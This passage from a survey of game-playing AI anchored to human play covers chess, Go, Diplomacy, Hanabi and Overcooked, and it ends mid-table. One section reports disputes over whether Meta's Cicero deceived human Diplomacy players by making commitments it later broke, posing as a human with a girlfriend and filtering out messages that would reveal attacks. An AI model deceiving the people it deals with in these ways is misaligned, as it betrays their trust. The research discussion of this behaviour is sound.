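Search improved every policy at a suitable c and harmed every policy at c = 0.5. The Maia team varied the number of simulations, so the loss they saw could have come from setting c too low.

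The program with search also played 1,000 games at each setting against the same policy without search. At most settings, search made the program both stronger and better at predicting human moves, and at some of these settings it won more than 90 percent of games. Both sides chose moves at random according to their probabilities, so the policy without search sometimes played blunders to which it had given a low probability. This may have widened the margin.

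Strength and similarity to human play rose together because the cloned policies were weaker than the people they imitated. The network picks a move without looking ahead, while a player rated 1900 also calculates a few moves ahead and notices when a natural-looking move loses a piece. According to Jacob and colleagues, Maia 1900 is hundreds of rating points weaker than the players it imitates, except in the fastest games, where people also rely on intuition. A short search removes errors that those players would have avoided. With a looser anchor, the search increasingly selects moves that the players would not have considered, and it predicts their moves less accurately.

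The best gain was 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900, and the best c fell from 5 to 2. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value. Weak players also make different mistakes from one another. Always choosing the most probable move averages these out, so low-rated Maia networks that do this already seem to play better than the people they imitate, which leaves search less to correct. Each network gained more when predicting players rated above those it had learned from, so closely anchored search may imitate some of what people learn as they improve.

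This method works only in games where players take turns and see the whole board, so Jacob and colleagues devised a different algorithm for Diplomacy. They did not test the chess and Go programs against people.

### Maia-2

Maia's nine networks were trained separately, so their predictions can be inconsistent across ratings. One may predict that players at a certain rating will find the right move, the next that slightly better players will blunder, and a third that still better players will find it. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine with a single network that receives both players' ratings as input. It predicted moves with an average accuracy of 53.3 percent across weak, middling and strong players, compared with 51.4 percent for the best single Maia network. The researchers estimate that 73 percent of the gain came from the new design and the rest from more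 training data.

Raising the player's rating increased the probability of the correct move at every step in 27 percent of positions with Maia-2 and about 1 percent with Maia. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22 percent of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6 percent. A designer who wants an anchor at a particular skill level can therefore set the rating in Maia-2 with less risk of erratic behavior than in Maia.

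### Allie

The chess program Allie searches longer when it predicts that a person would think longer. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million fast games from Lichess. Its network takes the moves so far and predicts the next move, the time a person would spend on it and the result of the game. The number of simulations is proportional to the predicted time and averages 50 per move. Allie's training came entirely from human games, including its training to estimate who is winning.

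A longer search also weakens the anchor. In a position with 30 legal moves, λ is about half as large after 500 simulations as after 50. Allie therefore departs most easily from the human policy in positions where people think longest, and where their moves are also hardest to predict at a glance.

Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Allie and Maia in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. A well-matched program would win half its games against opponents of any rating. For each 200-point rating band, they estimated each program's rating from its results against players in that band and compared the estimate with those players' average rating.

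| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Rating against 1100-rated players | Rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 simulations for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, simulations matched to thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Against strong players, the time-matched search added almost 400 points. About half of that gain came from spending the same amount of computation on the positions where people would think longer. Against weak players, both kinds of search made Allie slightly too strong. This fits the earlier finding that search improves predictions mostly for stronger players. On recorded games, search increased accuracy only for players rated about 2300 and above.

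### KataGo's human-trained network

Go players received a similar tool in July 2024, when KataGo, an open-source program that learns from self-play, added a network trained on human games. The announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* explains that the network can imitate players of a chosen rank, or professionals from a chosen year as far back as 1800. Users can also use the network to bias KataGo's analysis toward lines that people would play.

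Allie learned both its moves and its evaluations of positions from people, whereas KataGo can combine a human policy with the evaluations of a superhuman program. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes* includes settings for play that is very strong, possibly slightly above human level, but keeps some human style. KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests using the human network in teaching to help choose which of a player's mistakes are most worth reviewing.

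### Maia-3 and Matilda

A clone has since predicted human moves more accurately than the programs that search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens and learns which squares are relevant to one another in each position. It reached 57.1 percent accuracy on Allie's test set without any search. Allie reached 55.7 percent without search and 55.9 percent with it, and Maia-2 reached 52.0 percent. The comparison with Maia-2 is somewhat uneven, because the test positions came from fast games and Maia-2 had learned from slower ones. Maia-3's largest version has 79 million parameters to Allie's 355 million, and a version with only 5 million reached 55.4 percent.

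Part of Maia-3's accuracy comes from seeing the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Under the rules of chess, most of this history doesn't affect which move is best, but it reveals what a player has been planning. *Maia-2* had dismissed the effect as small. *Otter* (2026) presents a model that also receives earlier moves and information about time. The model correctly predicted 55.2 percent of moves with these inputs, compared with 47.6 percent for a simpler version that saw only the current position.

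*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether search can still improve on Maia-3. Matilda takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, has Stockfish evaluate each, and uses a small network to adjust their probabilities. The adjustments start at zero, so Matilda begins as an exact copy of Maia-3. It then learns from the moves people made, with no penalty for departing from Maia-3. Stockfish's evaluations count only as far as they help predict the human move, so the data determine how far Matilda departs from Maia-3.

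Carlson measured the average of −log τ(a), where τ(a) is the probability the policy gives to the player's actual move a. The measure is lower when the policy gives human moves more probability. Matilda reduced it by about 0.5 percent for players rated 2500 to 2800, by 4.3 percent for those rated 2800 to 2900 and by 21.9 percent for those above 3000. In fast games by players above 3000, move-prediction accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent.

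The setup partly explains the sudden improvement at 2800. Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations for all positions above 2800, but between 2500 and 2800 only for those from the slower "rapid" games, which were a small share of the data. For players rated 2700 to 2800, the reduction was 6.8 percent in rapid games and 0.4 percent in fast ones. Maia-3 learned only from fast games, so Matilda may have gained some of the 6.8 percent by adapting to the slower pace. Still, the results do not show that search becomes useful only at 2800. Jacob and colleagues had already found a gain at 1900 with an older clone.

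A better-controlled test compared two copies of the model with identical training data from players above 2800, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced the error by 2.3 percent for players below 2900 and by 9.6 percent for those above 3000. The copy without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5 percent. The evaluations helped most, by 41 percent, where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the player avoided. This directly supports the idea that search supplies the calculation a clone lacks.

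Carlson repeated the comparison in Go with KataGo's human-trained network. Search improved predictions of professionals' moves by 1.8 percent in games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2 percent in games from 2025, but made almost no difference for strong amateurs. The professionals in the earlier games had not yet seen AlphaGo, so they cannot have learned their moves from such programs.

The chess figures for the highest ratings need replication. Between 76 and 98 percent of the original data for ratings above 3000 came from declared computer accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts, which left 105 players. If some of those players secretly consulted a chess program, Stockfish's evaluations would predict their moves because a program had suggested them.

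### What move-prediction accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on the policy's most probable move. If people choose three moves in some position with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, no policy can exceed 40 percent accuracy there. A policy that gives the first move a probability of 0.99 gets the same accuracy as one that matches all three probabilities. But an anchor's other probabilities matter, because they determine the agent's penalty for each departure from the anchor.

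*UniMaia* (2026) also reports expected accuracy, the average probability that a policy gives to the move played. This measure does not solve the problem, because the overconfident policy in the example scores 0.40 and the correct one only 0.35. Perplexity, the exponential of the average −log τ(a), ranks them correctly. Lower is better, and the overconfident policy scores about 24 while the correct one scores about 3. Maia-2 has a perplexity of 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best Maia network.

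Accuracy also weights all wrong predictions equally, although a single blunder can lose a game. Two programs with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in strength. Time-matched search raised Allie's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but its rating against 2500-rated players by 392 points.

The usual tests leave out openings and moves made in a hurry, although people play differently when short of time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that takes time into account. It beat Maia-3 by 1.3 points over all positions and by 4.9 points when players had almost no time left. Shuffling the time information removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points. Maia-3's weakness in such positions is unsurprising because it had not trained on them, but most of that weakness would not have shown up in the usual tests.

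Accuracy also barely reflects individual style. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) trained Maia-2 further on particular players' games, which raised average accuracy by only 0.5 percent. The paper calls accuracy a limited measure of style.

Another problem is that the test positions come from games between people, while a program must also handle positions that its own moves produce. Allie's opponents often complained about blunders late in the game, even though its accuracy on recorded games was highest near the end. Allie's moves may have led to endings that are rare in human games, or people may have judged it more harshly because they knew it was a program. Opponents also complained that Allie sometimes took a long time to move when only one move was reasonable.

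Experiments with human opponents measure some of what accuracy misses, but few exist. In a randomized trial on Lichess, Tang and colleagues found that people asked for a rematch 41.2 percent of the time after playing Maia-2 and 40.3 percent after playing Maia. The difference is small and could reflect enjoyment as much as human likeness. Zhang and colleagues propose a test in which players don't know whether their opponent is a person or a program.

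## Diplomacy agents anchored to human play, 2021 to 2022

In Diplomacy, a board game for seven, players need allies to win, so a program that misjudges how people cooperate can lose despite excellent tactics. A chess program, by contrast, can beat any person without a model of how people play.

Each player starts with three or four armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 75 provinces. Of these, 34 are supply centers, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province, help an army cross water, or support another unit. It can also support another player's unit, but the support only counts if it matches that player's order. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn.

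In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders. Many games end in a draw, and a common rule then divides the points in proportion to the square of the number of centers each player holds. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centers would score 61, 24 and 15 percent. The average score across all seven players is always 14.3 percent.

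### Why self-play can settle on the wrong convention

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game may have many equilibria, but a policy from any of them guarantees the same minimum average result against every opponent, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds.

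Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) argued in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that this guarantee disappears when players have to coordinate. They treat a convention as one of several equilibria, such as driving on the left or on the right. Two conventions are incompatible if it is not an equilibrium for one player to follow the first while everyone else follows the second.

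Suppose two allies in Diplomacy, A and B, want to capture a province. Either A's unit can move in with support from B's, or B's can move in with support from A's. The attack succeeds only if both players follow the same plan.

| | B follows plan 1 | B follows plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A follows plan 1 | 1 for each | 0 for each |
| A follows plan 2 | 0 for each | 1 for each |

Copies of a self-play agent can score 1 under either plan, so training does not favor the plan that people use. If people follow plan 1 in 90 percent of cases, an agent that has settled on plan 2 scores only 0.1 on average with them. More self-play would not help, because the agent already plays perfectly with its copies.

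A human anchor can break the tie between the two plans. Suppose we penalize each player by λ KL(π‖τ), where τ is the human 90–10 split in favor of plan 1. With λ = 1, the only equilibrium has both players following plan 1 about 96 percent of the time. With λ = 0.1, there is a second equilibrium in which both follow plan 2 more than 99.9 percent of the time. The penalty eliminates this wrong convention only if λ is above about 0.18. Below that, the outcome also depends on where learning starts.

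Lerer and Peysakhovich combined self-play with a small set of recorded actions from the group that the agent would join. Their objective adds the log-probability that the agent's policy gives to those actions, which acts like a penalty on KL(τ‖π) in the recorded situations. In a traffic simulation with ten agents, some self-play runs learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty recorded actions were enough to steer training to the group's convention, though far too few to clone a good driver. In another test, a speaker had to direct a listener to one of three landmarks using 20 symbols, which allows at least 6,840 incompatible languages, and pairs of agents from separate runs could not communicate.

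Recorded behavior also helped agents find a better convention than they found on their own. Two agents could collect plants separately for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Self-play never led to joint hunting, because hunting earned nothing until the partner had also learned to hunt. When training included a moderate number of records from successful hunters, the agents often learned to hunt together.

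The existing groups in these tests were made up of programs, not people. The method also assumes that the group has already settled on an equilibrium, which real people may not have done.

### DORA

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human data. At each position, a policy network proposes sets of orders for every player, and DORA varies some of them to discover better ones. DORA then searches for an equilibrium among these candidates, using a value network to estimate how good the resulting positions are for each player. Both networks learn from the result.

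In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where conventions don't matter, DORA averaged 78 percent against top human players after a correction for luck. The researchers then tested it in the seven-player game by placing one agent among six copies of another. The earlier program SearchBot searches with networks trained on human games, so it stands in for humanlike opponents.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
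|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below the 14.3 percent average when playing among SearchBots, but poor tactics alone cannot explain this, because SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. The two DORA runs differed only in their random seed, yet each did badly among copies of the other, as one would expect if each had learned its own conventions. DORA still scored above average against weak humanlike players, with 22.8 percent among six copies of DipNet, an older program that imitates people, but SearchBot scored 49.4 percent in the same setting.

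HumanDNVI-NPU started from networks trained on human games. During training, it kept using the original human policy to propose orders, but it was not penalized for choosing unusual ones from those proposals. It became much stronger than SearchBot among humanlike opponents, so starting from human play helped self-play find more compatible conventions. But its play had drifted from human play, and Jacob and colleagues found that it predicted only 37.8 percent of the orders people gave to individual units, compared with 29.1 percent for DORA.

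### How piKL-Hedge works

In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on orders that other players are choosing at the same moment, so the tree search used in chess and Go does not work. Jacob and colleagues instead devised piKL-Hedge, which adds a human anchor to a standard algorithm called hedge.

On each turn, the program draws up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a policy cloned from human games. A value network estimates each player's eventual score after any combination of these. The program must then solve a one-turn game in which each player chooses one of their sets of orders.

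Hedge solves it by simulating many rounds. In each round, every player draws an action at random from their current policy. The algorithm then updates Q(a), the average reward that action a would have earned against the other players' choices so far, and sets

π(a) ∝ exp( Q(a)/κ ),

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The temperature κ shrinks as the rounds proceed, so the policy increasingly favors the actions with the best record. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of each player's policies over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. In other games, hedge guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain by committing in advance to a single action.

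piKL-Hedge changes what each player wants. Player i now maximizes

u(π_i, π_others) − λ · KL(π_i‖τ_i),

where u is the expected reward and the anchor τ_i is the cloned policy. The update becomes

π(a) ∝ exp( [Q(a) + λ · log τ(a)] / (κ + λ) ).

This policy maximizes the average of Q, minus the KL penalty, plus κ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. With λ = 0, it is ordinary hedge. As κ approaches zero, it becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the solution from the first section. Here, however, Q depends on the other players, who are adjusting their own policies in the same way.

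In the two-plan game, let λ = 1 and suppose that κ starts at 1. Q is zero for both plans before the first round, so each player's odds of choosing plan 1 are the square root of the human odds of 9 to 1, or 3 to 1. Both players usually choose plan 1, so its average payoff rises above plan 2's. When κ has become negligible, the gap is about 0.91, and the odds settle at 9 · e^0.91, or about 22 to 1, which is the 96 percent equilibrium described above.

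Jacob and colleagues prove that after T rounds, a player's average shortfall from the best fixed policy, including penalties for leaving the anchor, is at most on the order of (log T)/T. They describe the result as an equilibrium in which each player's policy is optimal given the others' policies and these penalties. In a two-player zero-sum game, this equilibrium is also close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, with an error that grows with λ. If the anchor is uniform, the method reduces to quantal response equilibrium, an economic model in which people choose worse actions exponentially less often.

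The program with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6 percent more accurately. Search had improved on a clone's predictions in chess and Go, but it never clearly did so in Diplomacy. In a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL-Hedge averaged 32.9 percent with λ = 0.001, and a similar search without a penalty averaged 31.3 percent. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the pool is only weak evidence that the penalty made the program stronger. There is better evidence that the penalty made the program more humanlike without making it weaker.

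### DiL-piKL and its player types

A single λ models every player as equally willing to depart from common practice. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a probability distribution over several values. The new algorithm, distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), draws a λ for each player in each round of the search and uses it to update that player's policy. The higher the λ, the more a player must stand to gain before departing from what people usually do.

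After the search, the agent chooses its own orders with a low λ. The simulated opponents still treat it as a random member of the population, because real opponents would not know its type either. The possible values of λ were 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely. The agent used 0.0001 for itself, except on the first turn, when it used higher values so that its openings would vary more, as people's do.

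At extreme values of λ, the method reduces to simpler ones. If every player's λ is very large, it returns the cloned policy. If every λ is zero, it searches for an ordinary equilibrium, without a bias toward human conventions. If the agent's λ is zero and the other players' are very large, the agent plays a best response to cloned humans.

A best response to clones is optimal for playing with people only if people make as many mistakes as their clones. Suppose the clone gives a neighbor a 10 percent chance of a blunder that would lower the neighbor's score by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search reduces this chance to 6.3 percent with λ = 0.1, to less than 0.1 percent with λ = 0.01, and to almost zero with the two lowest values. The average across the four values is 1.6 percent.

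Now suppose the agent can make a move that gains 0.2 if the blunder happens and loses 0.01 otherwise. The move's expected value against the clone is 0.1 · 0.2 − 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.011, so the best response makes it. An agent that uses DiL-piKL would not, because the expected value against the mixture of types is about −0.007. A best response trained against the clone can also overfit to other quirks that people don't share.

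### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues replaced DORA's equilibrium search with DiL-piKL and trained an agent called Diplodocus by self-play with a fixed human anchor. Its value network learned to value positions on the assumption that players continue in a humanlike way but make fewer blunders than clones. This matters for defensive lines that hold only with accurate play. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

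The researchers first tested the agents in games with a population of other programs, then entered four of the agents in a tournament with people. The scores in the table are percentages, and those from the games with programs have a standard error of 1 point.

| Agent | Training | Score in the program population | Score in the human tournament | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a human anchor, lower λ | 29 | 26 ± 4 | 3 |
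| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor, higher λ | 28 | 27 ± 4 | 1 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU, retrained | Self-play from human-trained networks, with human proposals | 20 | Did not play | |
| BRBot | Best response to cloned humans | 18 | 23 ± 4 | 6 |
| DNVI | Self-play from human-trained networks | 15 | Did not play | |
| HedgeBot | Human-trained networks, with search but no penalty | 14 | Did not play | |
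| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13 | 13 ± 3 | 32 |

The population results suggest that an anchor works better when it lasts throughout training. DNVI also started from networks trained on human games, but nothing kept it close to them during later training, and it did little better than DORA. However, five of the eight baseline programs in the population used DiL-piKL. Diplodocus may have had an advantage among programs that resembled it, so the games with people are more informative.

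The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The people knew that one opponent was an agent but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion. The ranks come from Elo ratings of the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games. The ratings account for the strength of the opponents and the starting country, since some countries have better prospects than others.

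Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too large to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6. Its lead over DORA was 14 points with a standard error of 5, which is much stronger evidence. The person ranked second had played only 13 games. Two other people had higher average scores than either version of Diplodocus, but one had played two games and the other one. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified.

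DORA's 13 percent is close to the average for all players, so it could still compete with people despite its unfamiliar conventions. But those conventions seem to have kept it from using much of the skill it showed in the two-player game.

Three expert players also judged the agents without knowing which was which. Each expert reviewed seven games by each agent, one for each starting country, and no two experts saw the same games. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most humanlike and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One expert called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, while a second called it very weak. The second expert praised Diplodocus-High's cooperation in one game but thought it tried to fight everyone in others. The experts saw so few games by each agent that they may have been reacting to particular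 games as much as to the agents.

The experts' comments on the other two agents suggest how conventions affect play. DORA started fights with its neighbors and did not anticipate that the people it attacked would turn against it. BRBot kept offering support to almost everyone, which one expert considered no better than offering it to no one. With some of its support orders, it invited other players to take its own centers.

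During training, the researchers measured how often each agent's most probable orders matched those that people gave in about 630 games the clone was not trained on. DORA and DNVI moved further from human play as training progressed. Diplodocus-High kept most of its accuracy in matching human orders while its score against humanlike opponents rose.

### Cicero

The full game adds negotiation in ordinary language, where the argument from conventions is most obvious, because an agent that learned to talk by self-play would have no reason to use English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Cicero, a Meta agent that negotiates with people by text message, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They trained its 2.7-billion-parameter language model on almost 13 million messages from about 40,000 human games.

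A separate planner chooses Cicero's orders and what its messages should be about. The planner is anchored to a cloned policy that predicts orders from both the board and the conversation. A promise in a message therefore changes that policy's predictions of what people will do, which changes the planner's predictions too.

For each other player, Cicero's planner runs DiL-piKL on Cicero and that player, using an anchor based on their private conversation. The search can depart from this anchor, so if breaking a promise would benefit the other player enough, it predicts that they may break it, without a separate lie detector. In one example, Cicero, playing France, asked England to end their fighting. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85 percent probability that England would retreat, and began to withdraw. When England instead demanded that France leave two provinces undefended, Cicero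 withdrew a fleet but kept its armies in place.

Cicero then chooses the set of orders a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a),

where u(a) is its expected score given the predictions about the other players. This is the usual penalized objective for a player that doesn't randomize. Cicero used λ = 0.003 here and a larger λ to predict other players. If people in its position would choose some orders only once in a thousand times, the penalty for choosing them is about 0.02, or two percentage points of the final score. The anchor therefore has a strong influence on what Cicero expects from others but only a mild one on its own orders.

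Cicero's value network also came from self-play with a fixed human anchor. Simulating conversations during this training would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used a single anchor for the combined orders of all seven players. People who have negotiated often give coordinated orders, so a policy cloned from combined orders reflects the effects of dialogue without simulating it.

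The language model writes each message using Cicero's planned orders and the orders Cicero is seeking from the recipient. Filters then remove nonsense, messages that contradict the plan, and messages likely to harm Cicero's prospects, for example by revealing an attack to its victim.

Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The website had told users that the site took part in AI research, but the players did not know that Cicero was in their games. Only the complete system played in the league, so the result does not show how much the anchor contributed.

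### Disputes about honesty and dialogue

Cicero's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." They trained the model that labels the intentions behind messages on examples they judged truthful, and they based Cicero's messages on the orders it planned to give.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deception by AI systems, disputes this description. It cites messages from Cicero's games, including a commitment it considers deceptive from the start and a message in which Cicero posed as a person with a girlfriend. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive, although it accepts that the developers aimed for honesty. It defines deception by what a system leads others to believe rather than what its makers intended, and cites the filter that conceals hostile plans.

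The two sides disagree partly because they define honesty differently. Cicero's messages were supposed to match its plan when it sent them, but it recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could make a sincere promise and later break it. The anchor penalized breaking a promise only to the extent that people rarely break such promises, and at λ = 0.003 even a modest gain could outweigh the penalty. A later change of plan would not excuse a promise that contradicted the plan when Cicero sent it, and the developers acknowledge that some such messages got past the filters.

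*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Cicero and people broke their word in 24 games. The people knew that some of their opponents were programs. Software compared the moves players promised in their messages with the orders they gave. It found broken commitments in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. People nevertheless believed that 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. The software's counts are rough, since only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed broken alliances that did not involve a specific move.

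Wongkamjan and colleagues also questioned whether dialogue contributed much to Cicero's success. Cicero won 20 of their 24 games, but it played 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. It also averaged more supply centers than people did with each of the seven countries, which is better evidence of its strategic skill.

In 180 further games between seven copies of Cicero, the researchers let three of the copies send messages. Those three gained an estimated 0.2 more supply centers when their messages were about planned moves than when they were random messages from old games, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers. But the copies shared the same planner and conventions, so they may have needed messages less than a program and a person would.

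In the games with people, the researchers recorded each player's intended orders before negotiation and counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player adopted a suggested move they had not planned. People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9 percent. Some of this gap may reflect distrust of a known program, because players got better at identifying Cicero as each game went on.

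## Cooperating with human partners in Hanabi and Overcooked

Players in Diplomacy cooperate only when it suits them, but in Hanabi and Overcooked all players receive the same score, so an agent gains nothing from its partner's mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between competition and cooperation with two tiny games. In the competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative game, an agent that counts on a perfect partner expects 8 points and gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner errs.

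Overcooked is a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. In the research version, two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The players have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way. One kitchen is a narrow loop where they collide if they walk in opposite directions. In another, neither player can reach everything, so neither can make soup alone.

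Hanabi is a card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain color or number. The team tries to build each color in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, up to 25. Three wrong plays end the game, usually with a score of zero.

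Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meaning by convention. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cites a program that averages 24.6 points when playing with a copy of itself. But when *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate training runs, the pairs scored barely above zero.

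### Training beside a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained one clone of human play on half the games and a second on the other half. The first clone served as a training partner for a reinforcement learning agent, and the second stood in for an unfamiliar person in tests. The training partner was not an anchor, because training did not penalize the agent for behaving differently from it. In most kitchens, the researchers began with self-play and switched to the clone gradually, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the cooking.

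Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. One agent had trained with the clone, one by self-play, and one in a small population of learning agents. The agent trained with the clone scored highest in three kitchens and about matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each of them was statistically significant. The researchers had removed 41 games, some because they were incomplete and many because people mostly watched or obstructed the agent. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

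The advantage was larger in simulation, probably because people, unlike the clone, adapt. One self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way, so people learned to move. But adapting could not fix every problem. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one and waited there while its partner filled the other.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether their result came from the clone's randomness rather than its imitation of people. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent may have encountered more situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because training in a population had not helped, but that population had only three members.

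### Anchored search in Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty itself to Hanabi. They cloned a policy from about 236,000 two-player games on a public website, where the average score was 15.9. Their program uses a neural network to estimate which cards it might be holding, then simulates each legal move to the end of the game, assuming that both players follow the clone afterwards. Its policy is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the formula from the first section, where Q(a) is the average final score after move a.

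The values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because scores run up to 25. With λ = 10, a gain of one point raises a move's odds by only 11 percent, but a loss of 15 points reduces them by a factor of 4.5. The search therefore makes large mistakes much less likely and otherwise changes the human policy little. The table shows how well each policy predicted human moves and what score two copies of it achieved when playing together.

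| Policy | Human moves predicted | Score when sampling moves | Score when taking the top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 63.6% | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| Search, λ = 10 | Slightly more, within the error | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| Search, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| Search, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Search without an anchor | 25.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 |

At λ = 10, the search made the program much stronger without making its predictions worse. Removing the anchor lowered the score, even though the program was playing with a copy of itself and not with people. Each copy's search is based on the assumption that its partner follows the clone, which is false when both copies search. The anchor keeps them close enough to the clone for the assumption to be roughly right. The estimates of hidden cards may also become less reliable as play moves away from the clone. When only one player searched, a version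 without an anchor that calculated the hidden-card probabilities exactly scored 23.5, more than the anchored version with learned estimates.

### The three stages of piKL3

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, combined this search with a training partner. They wanted to avoid two problems familiar from chess and Diplomacy: clones are often weaker than the people they imitate, and an agent trained against a clone can overfit to its quirks. Their method, piKL3, uses an anchor in each of its three stages.

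The first stage builds a better model of people. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games in which both players searched as above, with the human clone as the anchor. The program drew each player's λ from near one of four typical values: 1, 2, 5 or 10. A new network then learned to imitate these games, with the typical value as an input so it could represent players of different strengths. Two copies of this network playing together scored 21.8 at λ = 10 and 22.7 at λ = 1. Generating the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

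In the second stage, an agent learns to cooperate with this human model. Like Cicero, it chooses the move with the highest value of Q(a) + λ · log τ(a), where τ is still the original clone and λ is 0.1. A move that people make once in a thousand times therefore needs a Q about 0.69 points higher than a move they almost always make. This mainly settles close decisions in favor of the human move. The training rule does not include the λ · log τ(a) penalty in Q, so the agent does not take into account the penalties on its later moves.

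The last stage adds search during play, with λ = 2. The search is anchored to the trained agent rather than the human clone, and it assumes that the partner follows a version of the human model. It is meant to catch serious mistakes in situations the agent never met in training, since a few simulated moves usually reveal such mistakes.

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people of varied skill. Each played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3 and one with an agent trained against the original clone without an anchor. All players were anonymous, and both programs paused before moving so that their speed would not identify them as programs. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

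| Players | With a human expert | With the unanchored agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
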